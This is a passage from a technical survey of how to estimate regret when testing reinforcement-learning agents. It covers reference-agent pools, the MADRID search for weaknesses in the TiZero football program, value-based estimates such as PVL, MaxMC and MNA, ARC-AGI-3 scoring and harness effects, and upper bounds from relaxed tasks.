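| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

The sealed maze still gets 0, as PAIRED intended. But B now ranks above C, even though B's true regret is only a third of C's.

Using the antagonist's average return instead would remove the effect of luck. But it would also reduce the estimate for maze C to 0, because a copy of the agent has the same average, and it would ignore the proof that a route exists. An evaluator can often solve this problem by replaying the moves from the best attempt. If they succeed every time, the best return is a sound lower bound on the optimum. Otherwise, the average is safer.

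Replacing negative estimates with 0 can introduce a similar bias. The best-performing settings for PAIRED in Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments did this with negative regret. Suppose two identical agents that succeed half the time make one attempt each. The difference between their scores averages 0, since it is 1 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −1 a quarter of the time. Replacing each −1 with 0 raises the average to 0.25. An evaluator should therefore average over the attempts before replacing a negative result with 0.

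A fixed antagonist can also be too weak. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites. They point out that if the antagonist stops improving, PAIRED only pushes the protagonist to become as good as the antagonist. Their alternative, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever of the two agents did better as the antagonist:

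estimated regret = the higher of the two returns − the average of the two returns

The formula gives half the difference between the two agents' returns, whichever agent scores higher. If the agent under evaluation succeeds and the other fails, the result is 0.5, even though the evaluated agent did perfectly. That suits a trainer who wants to improve both agents, but not an evaluator looking for one agent's weaknesses.

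The evidence on whether it helps training is mixed. Dennis and colleagues tried the same idea in their mazes and got worse results than with the original formula. Gur and colleagues reported significantly better results on websites than with the original formula, but their full method also adjusted the adversary's reward for complexity according to whether the agents could solve the task.

### The best of several reference agents

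Averaging each agent's attempts doesn't remove the bias if the evaluator then picks the highest average from a pool, because the averages are still noisy and the highest tends to belong to an agent that was lucky. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) relates this error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

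Suppose a pool contains ten reference agents, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and each attempts the test four times. The best of the ten averages has an expected value of about 0.86, so the estimated optimum is 0.36 too high. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper limit on this bias. For K agents it is:

√((K − 1)/K × the sum of the variances of the K averages)

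In the example, each average has a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, which makes the limit 0.75. With 100 attempts per agent, the limit falls to 0.15.

The bias is largest when the agents are about equally good. It nearly disappears when one is far ahead of the others, as simulations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrate. A pool of near-identical versions of one program is therefore a bad case, because each version adds another chance of a lucky score but little new ability.

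The simplest remedy is to choose the best reference agent from one batch of attempts and measure its score on a new batch. The new measurement is right on average for the chosen agent, whose true score can't exceed that of the best agent in the pool. If the evaluator picks the wrong agent, the estimated optimum is therefore too low on average, which is safer for a lower bound than being too high. The survey notes that double estimators, which separate choosing from measuring, reduce the bias. However, they aren't always more accurate. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* found that the bias and variance of related methods based on cross-validation depend heavily on the problem.

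### Searching for a football program's weaknesses

The fullest example of testing a finished system with reference agents is MADRID, the method Samvelyan and colleagues used to examine TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. Their 51 reference policies were 48 checkpoints (copies of TiZero saved at different stages of its training) and three scripted bots supplied with the game, at easy, medium and hard settings.

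A level specifies the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play stops when either side scores or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. A team gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal. To estimate TiZero's regret, the researchers have the reference policy play against TiZero from the starting position, and then have TiZero play against a copy of itself from the same position:

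estimated regret = reference's score against TiZero − TiZero's score against itself

The result lies between −2 and 2. An estimate of 1 can mean that the reference scores a goal where TiZero does not, or that TiZero concedes a goal to its own copy where the reference does not.

A search for the highest regret alone could return thousands of variations on one mistake. MADRID avoids this with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible levels into cells and keeps the best one found in each. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball and kept a separate set of cells for each reference policy, which makes 8,160 places in the archive. The search works as follows:

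1. Generate random levels, estimate their regret and store them in the matching cells.
2. Pick a stored level together with its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play the new level four times with each team and average the estimated regret.
4. Find the cell for the new ball position. Store the new level there if the cell is empty or if its estimated regret is higher than that of the level already there.
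5. Repeat from step 2.

Each search ran for 5,000 iterations, which took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

"Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity" compared its method, MADRID, with two simpler searches. The random baseline generated new levels without keeping an archive. Its average estimated regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero plays better than all 51 reference policies from ordinary random positions. The targeted baseline kept an archive but filled it with newly generated levels instead of altering stored ones. It matched MADRID early on and then fell behind. On MADRID's levels, a reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games had no goals.

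Later checkpoints exposed more regret than earlier ones, and the scripted bots exposed about as much as mid-training checkpoints. But a reference doesn't have to be a good player overall. Samvelyan and colleagues cite earlier work on Go in which specially trained opponents beat KataGo, a leading program, in more than 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat those opponents.

The researchers identified eleven weaknesses by watching the levels with the highest regret. Besides the own goals, TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes ran back and forth aimlessly. It sprinted constantly, even when shooting, although reference policies that stopped sprinting before a shot scored more often. In some positions the whole team ran back towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponent's, leaving one attacker without support.

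The scripted bots were particularly good at exposing two weaknesses in TiZero. They passed to better-placed teammates when TiZero kept the ball, and they shot promptly when TiZero hesitated long enough for the goalkeeper or a defender to take it. References built in a different way are valuable because the 48 checkpoints all came from a single training run, and regret measured against them won't reveal a mistake they all make from a given position.

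One of the eleven weaknesses also shows that the measured regret depends on the opponent. TiZero's defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who moves slowly can walk past. When a reference policy scores this way, the weakness is in TiZero's defending. The formula counts it as regret for TiZero's attack, because TiZero could have scored the same way against its copy but didn't. Against a team that tackles, the same starting position might produce no regret.

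In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan later used evolutionary search to look for varied prompts that cause a language model to produce undesirable output.

### What four repetitions can support

The finding that a weaker policy beat TiZero on about 90% of MADRID's levels rests on four repetitions per level. Suppose a reference policy and the target are equally good from some position, and each scores half the time and never concedes. Over four repetitions, the reference will come out ahead about 36% of the time, and about one time in seven it will lead by an average of 0.5 goals or more per repetition. A search that keeps the levels with the largest estimated gaps will keep many where the reference was ahead by chance, so 90% is likely to be an overestimate.

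Luck can't explain all of the stored regret, however. The targeted baseline also kept its highest estimates, so it benefited from luck in the same way. If the stored regret had been only luck, altering high-regret levels would have worked no better than generating new ones. MADRID did better than this baseline, which suggests that many of its levels have real regret and that similar levels share it. The recordings also support this, since passing to an offside player is a recognisable mistake whatever the score.

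The results are therefore good evidence that TiZero has these weaknesses, but poor evidence about the regret on any particular level. They are enough for developers who want to know what to fix, but an evaluator who wants to put individual levels into a fixed suite should replay them. In the example of two equal policies, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 0.35 after four repetitions and 0.05 after 200. Replaying only the levels the search kept also takes much less computation than using 200 repetitions throughout the search.

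### How the pool changes the verdict

Even with exact scores, the choice of references can decide which of two agents looks better. Suppose agents X and Y take two tests and serve as each other's references:

| Agent | Score, test 1 | Score, test 2 | Regret, test 1 | Regret, test 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Minimax regret favours X. Now the evaluator adds agent Z, which scores 0 on the first test and 0.9 on the second:

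| Agent | Score, test 1 | Score, test 2 | Regret, test 1 | Regret, test 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Y is now better than X, although neither agent's scores have changed. Z has shown that a much higher score is possible on the second test, where X is weakest. Decision theorists call this a violation of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding a third option shouldn't reverse the order of the first two.

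If the evaluator knew the true optimum, adding Z would not change the ranking of X and Y. Suppose the optimum is 0.8 on the first test and 0.9 on the second. The largest regret is then 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, so Y is better. X ranked higher in the first table only because the references underestimated the optimum on the second test by 0.4. Adding Z removed that error, so the reversal was an improvement. The order can still change if the evaluator widens the comparison class, for example by admitting agents with a map, because that changes the optimum.

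In a public ranking, a developer could therefore change the order of two competitors by entering a specialist like Z, which is useless on most tests and excellent on one. Regrets calculated with different pools also aren't comparable, so an evaluator who adds a reference has to recalculate the regret of every agent. Fixing the pool in advance keeps the ranking stable but also preserves any errors in the estimated optimum.

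Some training methods deliberately use a single fixed reference. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train the planning software of a self-driving car against simulated traffic in which a few vehicles behave aggressively. They calculate regret by subtracting the planner's result from that of a frozen reference planner facing the same attack, so a crash that neither planner can avoid adds little or nothing. But the reference is an earlier version of the same planner. If both versions handle an attack equally badly, the regret is zero, even if a different design would have handled it better.

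### References that go out of date

Even a good pool can become obsolete within months. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that learn the games' rules by writing programs, gives their number as 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. According to the April revision of the foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March, while people could solve every game. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records. That result comes from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. (A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory.)

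For an agent that scored 0.2% in March and hasn't changed since, regret measured against the best AI system was 0.3 percentage points in March and 62.5 in September. In March, an evaluator using AI references would have concluded that the agent was close to the best achievable score, but human references would have shown that it was far below it.

The scoring rule affects how to read these numbers. On each level that an agent completes, its score is the square of the human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's own:

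level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. An agent that completed every level with fourteen times as many actions would score about 0.5%. A very low reference score can thus come from agents that solve the games slowly or don't solve them at all. To find out whether a game is solvable, an evaluator should look at completed levels, not the score.

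People are a more durable reference than AI systems here, but their performance isn't optimal either. The human baseline is the action count of an upper-median player, and in September Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The March paper allowed level scores of up to 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Using even fewer actions doesn't raise the score, so regret calculated from these scores can't measure any further improvement.

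Astra's result also depended heavily on the harness. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If the comparison class includes the same model with a different harness, Astra's regret on the Standard harness is at least 37.2 points, none of which is due to the model's training. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than on the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

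OpenAI had described a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The leaderboard results made the other five levels look beyond the reach of current AI, but changing the settings was enough to solve them.

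Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the difference between models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92.1 points, but the gap is 54.9 points when both models are scored on the Standard harness.

Computing limits matter for the same reason. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates two kinds of ARC-AGI-3 result. Competition entries run offline on hidden games, with one graphics processor and a nine-hour limit. Commercial models have been run on the public games without those limits or any standardised checks. Astra's score shows that high scores are possible, but not that a competition entry could reach them within nine hours on one graphics processor.

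September's reference was already becoming outdated by December, when thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. If the comparison class stays the same, a newer model can't invalidate regret already proved with an older reference, so an evaluator only needs to recheck the tests left out of a suite because no reference did better than the agent.

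## Estimating regret from the agent's own value predictions

Reference agents take computing time, and for some tests no suitable one exists. Many learning agents, however, already have a *value function*, which looks like a possible substitute. It uses the agent's current observation to predict how much reward the agent will collect before the attempt ends if its policy stays the same. PPO, the learning algorithm used in this section's experiments, trains a value function alongside the policy, so the predictions require no extra computation.

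The agent's prediction at the start of a test estimates the score its current policy will get, J(a,t), rather than the best achievable score. Researchers therefore look for a proxy for the best achievable score in the agent's own attempts, usually in the moments when results were better than the agent predicted.

### Positive value loss and MaxMC

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) used two such estimates to decide which practice levels an agent should repeat. The method, a form of *prioritised level replay* (PLR), generates random levels, stores those with the highest scores and trains the agent on them again. The original PLR scored levels by the average size of the prediction errors in either direction, which Jiang and colleagues say does not generally correspond to regret.

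*Positive value loss* (PVL) counts only the errors in one direction. Let V(k) be the prediction at step k of an attempt and r(k) the reward at that step. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, does the same for later errors. Then:

δ(k) = r(k) + γV(k+1) − V(k)

A(k) = δ(k) + γλδ(k+1) + (γλ)²δ(k+2) + … to the end of the attempt

PVL = the average of A(k) over all steps, with negative values counted as 0

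If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and A(k) is the reward the agent collected from step k onwards minus the value it predicted at step k.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) replaces the result of the current attempt with R, the highest return the agent has so far achieved on the level:

MaxMC = the average of R − V(k) over all steps

Suppose our agent makes two short attempts at maze C, where reaching the goal earns 1. It has solved the maze before, so R is 1. With γ and λ set to 1, the estimates are:

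| Attempt | Predictions at the three steps | Return | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Failure | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The failed attempt has a PVL of 0 because the agent did worse than it predicted at every step. In effect, PVL treats the agent's result as the optimum when the agent beats its own predictions. Jiang and colleagues call the estimate "highly biased" because its targets depend on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

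MaxMC assumes that the agent's best return so far is the optimum. This makes the estimate depend less on the current policy, but *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that it works only if the agent has had enough attempts to achieve a good result. The paper adds that the formula suits only tasks that give rewards at the end. If an agent has already collected 8 of 10 available points and correctly predicts that it will get the other 2, R − V(k) is 10 − 2 = 8, although its regret is zero. In tasks with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the prediction at the start.

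### A test the agent has never passed

Even perfect predictions don't solve the main problem. In maze E, another program always follows an open route that our agent has never found. The table gives the average estimates for four mazes, using only the agent's prediction at the start and assuming it equals the agent's true success rate. In maze C, for example, the agent beats its prediction by 0.3 in 70% of attempts, so the average PVL is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

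| Maze | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sealed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (five corridors) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C (route sometimes missed) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| E (route never found) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxMC is accurate for maze C but much too high for maze B, where the agent's best return came from a lucky choice of corridors. Both estimates give maze E the same score as the sealed maze, although E is the one a tester would most like to find. If the agent overestimates its return in E and predicts 0.2, MaxMC falls to −0.2. An estimated optimum that stayed too low also limited ACCEL's performance in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' keys-and-chests environment.

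### Comparing the estimates with success rates

*No Regrets* examined PVL and MaxMC using a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. The researchers took the best agent from their PLR runs with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. From these they selected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bins from the lowest success rates to the highest. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's average PVL and MaxMC with its success rate, p, and its *learnability*, p(1 − p). Learnability is 0 for levels the agent always fails or always solves, and peaks at 0.25 for levels it solves half the time.

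MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered also received high scores.

MaxMC could be a good estimate of regret and still show no correlation with learnability. On a solvable level with an optimum of 1, regret is 1 − p, and if the levels are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, then 1 − p has no linear correlation with p(1 − p). The correlation with success rate is more damaging, because a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises. However, some levels in the lowest bin may have been unsolvable, and those should score 0. The researchers also didn't compare the estimates with true regret on individual levels, so the size of the errors is unknown.

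They suspect that the cause is poor value predictions. The robot senses only its immediate surroundings and the direction of the goal, so it can't easily tell a hard level from an easy one at the start. If it predicts 0.7 on every level, it beats its prediction by 0.3 whenever it succeeds. The average PVL is then 0.3 times the success rate p, so the easiest levels score highest. MaxMC is 0.3 for every level the robot has ever solved, whether it now solves the level once in ten attempts or every time.

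The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored when using PVL or MaxMC fit this explanation. Averaged over training, the agents' mean success rate on these levels was between 84% and 97%, and the mean learnability was at most 0.02. An evaluator who assembled a suite this way would fill it with tests that the agent passes.

The same paper has evidence that the problem is the estimates, not regret itself. The researchers trained further agents on the levels with the highest 1 − p, after excluding every level where the goal was out of reach. On the remaining levels, 1 − p is close to true regret. These agents did about as well as those trained with the paper's own method, both on each agent's worst random levels and on a set of hand-designed ones. No other method did as well on both. When the researchers left the unsolvable levels in, choosing the highest 1 − p was the same as choosing the levels with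 the worst scores, so it favoured unsolvable levels and performed poorly.

If a test is pass/fail, involves no chance apart from the agent's own choices, and has a proven solution, the best achievable score is 1 and the agent's regret is its failure rate. An evaluator can estimate that rate from repeated runs, without a value function.

### Why learnability suits training better than testing

The paper's own method, *Sampling for Learnability*, regularly runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so their product roughly measures how much improvement to expect from practice. The method outperformed the established ones in four environments, including a multi-robot version of the robot task.

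A tester is interested only in the room for improvement. Multiplying it by p gives a level that the agent solves once in twenty attempts the same learnability, 0.0475, as a level that it fails once in twenty. Maze E gets 0. Maze B gets the maximum of 0.25, although the agent could gain only 0.1 there. (The researchers restrict their method to environments without built-in randomness, which rules out maze B.)

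*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher et al., 2025) extends learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. For pass/fail results, learnability is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the return. The extended score therefore uses the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a level, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the level's average return moves away from the average over all stored levels. The factor was needed because, in several environments, returns also varied a lot on levels where agents did very badly. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to set such levels aside for now, but in testing it would discard some of the agent's worst failures.

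Even in training, learnability isn't always the better choice. In simple mazes, where Monette and colleagues could calculate true regret, their method did much better on the worst solvable levels when it used true regret than when it used learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid worlds with changing rules, they had to estimate regret with PVL, and their method beat earlier ones by a considerable margin only when it used learnability.

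### Adding errors about what happens next

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, try to improve PVL by adding something it leaves out. They divide the regret of a single action into three parts:

- the error in the estimate of the best achievable value from the current position
- the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the chosen one
- the difference in the value of what follows

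They argue that PVL reflects only the error in the value estimate. The value of what follows also depends on where an action leads, and a learned model of the environment may get this wrong. They therefore train a separate network to predict the next observation, and add its average error over the attempt:

estimated regret = PVL + α × average error in predicting the next observation

The number α sets the weight of the new term. Cho and colleagues state that the average error is an upper limit on the part of the future value gap that comes from mistaken predictions about the environment.

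The new term can be positive even if the agent has never succeeded, so maze E could now score above 0, but so could a sealed maze with an unfamiliar layout. A dice game would keep a high score however well the agent played, because nobody can predict the next roll. The formula also has no term for the difference in immediate reward. Tests may therefore score high because they are unfamiliar or unpredictable, whether or not the agent could have done better on them.

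TRACED combines this estimate with a measure of how much practice on one level helps on others, and uses both within ACCEL. Cho and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker and tested it on six kinds of terrain. ACCEL alone reached an average return of 50, and adding only the prediction error raised it to 78, but chance could explain the difference because the standard errors over five runs were 11 and 18. The full method reached 90. In mazes, removing the prediction error from the full method lowered the average success rate from 70% to 60%, again with a large standard error. Raising α from 1 to 100 reduced the success rate in the mazes to 7%.

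### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues object that PVL rewards levels where the agent did better than expected, whereas hard levels are usually those where it did worse. Their alternative, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), uses attempts where the agent reached a promising position but failed to use it.

The derivation assumes that the environment involves no chance and that the value function is exactly right. Take any attempt by the agent. Another policy could copy its first n actions, which would lead to the same position, and from there act as the agent normally does. The expected return of that policy is the reward from the first n steps plus the discounted value of the position it has reached. There is such a policy for every n, and the optimum is at least as high as the best of them:

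J*(t) ≥ the largest, over all n, of r(0) + γr(1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(n−1) + γⁿV(n)

At n = 0, this expression is simply V(0), the agent's own expected return. Subtracting V(0) from both sides gives a lower bound on regret:

regret(a,t) ≥ the largest value above − V(0)

Suppose the agent's predictions in a failed attempt are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, with γ = 1 and reward only at the goal. At the second step, the agent was in a position from which it succeeds 90% of the time. A policy that always went there first would score 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. PVL for the same attempt is 0.

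The argument fails when a learned prediction replaces the true value. The network might predict 0.9 for a position in a sealed maze, where no policy can score 0.9. In that case, the optimum may be far below the supposed lower bound. Taking the largest of many predictions makes an overestimate more likely, as does taking the best of several reference agents' noisy averages.

Mead and colleagues reduce this risk by searching for the best position only within short stretches of an attempt. They take that position's value and subtract what the agent had at the end of the stretch, counting both the reward collected and the prediction for the position reached. They combine stretches of different lengths and average the result over all steps. This average is no longer a proven bound, and an unsolvable level can still get a high score if the network overestimates some position in it. They therefore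 set MNA to 0 on every level the agent has never solved, so maze E again scores the same as maze A.

They tested MNA by training agents with PLR and ACCEL and measuring how often the agents solved hand-designed levels they had not seen. Some of the mazes had a locked door that the agent could open only after fetching a key. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent has to push boxes to their storage places. The success rates are averages over eight training runs:

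| Score used to choose levels | Mazes, PLR | Mazes, ACCEL | Locked doors, PLR | Locked doors, ACCEL | Sokoban, PLR | Sokoban, ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVL | 75% | 87% | 3% | 45% | 13% | 16% |
| MaxMC | 83% | 86% | 29% | 72% | 36% | 51% |
| MNA | 92% | 91% | 84% | 90% | 36% | 21% |

The gains are largest in levels with locked doors. In most random levels of this kind, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key, so the few levels that require the key are easy to overlook. Agents trained on random levels solved 52% of the test mazes, more than agents trained using PLR with either PVL or MaxMC. Agents trained using Sampling for Learnability solved 68%.

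The order changes in Sokoban, where ACCEL's success rate with MaxMC is more than twice its rate with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the solvable levels are already hard, so a score that favours hard levels helps less, but they didn't test this explanation separately. An evaluator can't assume that the best score in one environment will also be the best in another.

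### Using the estimates on a finished system

The gains from TRACED and MNA and the comparison with true regret in *No Regrets* all concern how well agents perform after training on the chosen levels. A level can be good practice without having high regret, so these gains don't show that a regret estimate is accurate. The 2,500-level comparison and the check of stored levels are more relevant to testing because they evaluate the scores directly, and both results are unfavourable to PVL and MaxMC.

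An evaluator may not have a value function, either because the developer released only the policy or because the system is a hand-written planner that never had one. The evaluator can instead run the system on many tests, record its observations and rewards, and train a network to predict the reward still to come. This requires access to what the system observes at each step as well as its final scores. The predictions will be least reliable on tests unlike those in the training data, and adversarial search tends to find such tests.

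If the simulator can save and restore positions, the evaluator can measure a position's value without a network by restarting the agent there many times and averaging the results. If the agent has memory, each restart must also restore the memory it had at that point. In an environment without chance, the lower bound behind MNA holds apart from sampling error, provided the evaluator measures the best position again with a fresh batch of runs.

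An evaluator who has only final scores can still compare the agent with itself. In their theoretical analysis, Monette and colleagues estimate regret as the highest possible return on a level minus the agent's average return. If the evaluator replaces the highest possible return with the highest observed one, the estimate becomes the agent's best return minus its average, which is PAIRED's formula with the agent as its own antagonist. On a pass/fail test, this estimate equals the failure rate if the agent has ever passed and 0 if it has not. A value function adds little here when the evaluator can repeat every test.

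Value predictions are more useful when there are too many candidates to run each one repeatedly. An evaluator with a million mazes could run each one once, rank them by MNA without its rule for unsolved levels, and repeat runs only on the highest-ranked. A maze like E will still rank low if the agent never comes near the goal and correctly predicts failure throughout. The evaluator should therefore also run a reference agent on a random sample of the mazes that the agent failed.

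## Upper bounds on the achievable score, and choosing tests under the remaining uncertainty

The best achievable score is at least as high as a reference agent's score but could be much higher, so a small estimated regret may only reflect a poor reference. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to speed up kernels, small programs that each perform one computation, such as multiplying matrices, and timed the results against an expert or production version of the same kernel. On one processor, the kernels that Claude Code wrote with Opus 4.8 ran 2.57 times as fast as those in ncnn, a general-purpose library, but only 0.70 times as fast as those in KleidiAI, which the chip designer Arm tunes by hand. The agent has no regret when measured against ncnn, but that may only mean that ncnn left a lot of room for improvement.

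The best achievable score is unknown for benchmarks built on unsolved problems. *FrontierCS* (2025) contains 156 computer-science problems with unknown optima, each with an expert's solution for comparison. In one, the task is to pack shapes made of squares as densely as possible, and both human experts and language models have found packings that are valid but not optimal. *InnoGym* (2025) scores agents against the best known solutions, which change as people find better ones. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that if the best known value is too low, every method looks closer to optimal than it is. The order of the methods on that problem stays the same.

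To find out how much regret could remain, an evaluator needs an upper bound U on the best achievable score. The agent's regret is then at most U − J(a,t).

### Making the task easier

An evaluator can get an upper bound by dropping some of the task's constraints and solving the easier version. Every solution to the original task still works in the easier one, so the optimum of the easier task can't be lower. In a maze, for example, the evaluator can remove all the walls. If the goal is 40 moves from the start even without walls and the step limit is 30, no agent can reach it and the optimum is 0. But if the limit is 60, an agent can reach the goal without walls, so the bound is 1.0 and the evaluator learns nothing about the optimum of the original maze.

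Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use this approach for 235 kernels that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. They ignore most of the practical difficulties of programming the chip and keep its physical limits. In its simplest form, described in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), the calculation is:

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

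Suppose a kernel needs 2 trillion operations and has to move 4 gigabytes of data. The chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and move 4,000 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 2 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 1 millisecond, so no program can finish in less than 2 milliseconds. If the agent's kernel takes 5 milliseconds, a better one could save at most 3 milliseconds.

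The bound can be too loose or too tight. If the calculation ignores how much data fits in the chip's fast memory, it may give a time that no program can reach. The bound is still valid, but it exaggerates the possible regret, so Lin and colleagues take this memory into account. A bound that is too tight is worse. If the calculation assumes 32-bit numbers but an agent may use shorter ones, or skip multiplications by zero, the agent can beat the supposed limit, because the bound holds only for a narrower comparison class than the one being tested.

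### Giving the solver more information

Another way to make a task easier is to give the solver information the agent can't have. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses this method, called *information relaxation*, to bound the value of decisions made under uncertainty. A solver given the outcome of every random event in advance does at least as well as the best policy without that information. Averaging the solver's results over many random outcomes therefore gives an upper bound on the agent's best average score.

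The bound can be very loose. In maze B, the agent has time to try three of the five corridors, so the optimum is 0.6. A solver that knows the right corridor succeeds every time, so the bound is 1.0. The remedy is to penalize the solver for using its knowledge. After each move, the solver's score falls by the amount by which the outcome raised the chance of success above what an uninformed agent could have expected. If the outcome lowered the chance below that expectation, the score rises by the difference.

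At the start of maze B, the best uninformed policy has a 0.6 chance of success. If the solver goes straight to the correct corridor, its chance rises to 1, so the charge is 0.4 and its final score is 0.6. An uninformed agent has a 0.2 probability of choosing the correct corridor first, which brings the same 0.4 charge. If its first choice is wrong, it has two tries left among four corridors, so its chance drops to 0.5 and it receives a credit of 0.1. Its average charge is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. The charges therefore don't lower the expected score of any policy that respects the agent's limits, but they reduce the upper bound to exactly 0.6.

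These charges were perfect because they used the optimal chances of success, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. Charges based on estimates also give a valid bound, provided they still average zero for an uninformed agent. Halving every charge in maze B gives a bound of 0.8. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) notes that a policy must be nearly optimal if its score is close to the bound. Our agent scores 0.5 in maze B, so the bound of 0.6 proves that it could gain at most 0.1.

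This method needs a simulator in which the evaluator can fix the random events in advance, and a solver that finds the true optimum once they are fixed. A solver that finds a good but suboptimal solution gives only a lower bound on the best score for the fixed-event version of the task, not an upper bound for the original task.

### The top of the scale and disagreement over labels

The easiest upper bound to obtain is the highest score the rules allow, which for a success rate is 1.0. Maze D has no better bound. On some tasks this nominal maximum is unattainable, so it overstates the possible regret. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes ten molecule-design tasks from the GuacaMol collection. It sets the upper reference at 1 for most of them but at 0.58 for Median1. An agent that scores 0.55 on Median1 is 0.45 below the nominal maximum but only 0.03 below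 that reference.

On classification tasks, the best achievable accuracy may be below 1 because people disagree about the right label. Suppose 70% of annotators would label a comment "joy" and 30% would label it "surprise". A classifier that answers "joy" matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, and no classifier that sees only the comment can do better:

best achievable accuracy on a comment = the share of annotators who would choose its most common label

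A classifier can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, so that rate is not an upper bound on its score. If 70% of annotators give a comment one label and 30% give it the other, two random annotators agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a classifier that predicts the majority label agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time.

Nobody knows the true shares. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With so few annotators per comment, simple counting makes people look more unanimous than they are. Three annotators will all choose "joy" for the comment above about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), which makes it look as if a classifier could be right every time. Annotators also make careless mistakes, and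 treating those as real ambiguity makes the estimated limit on accuracy too low.

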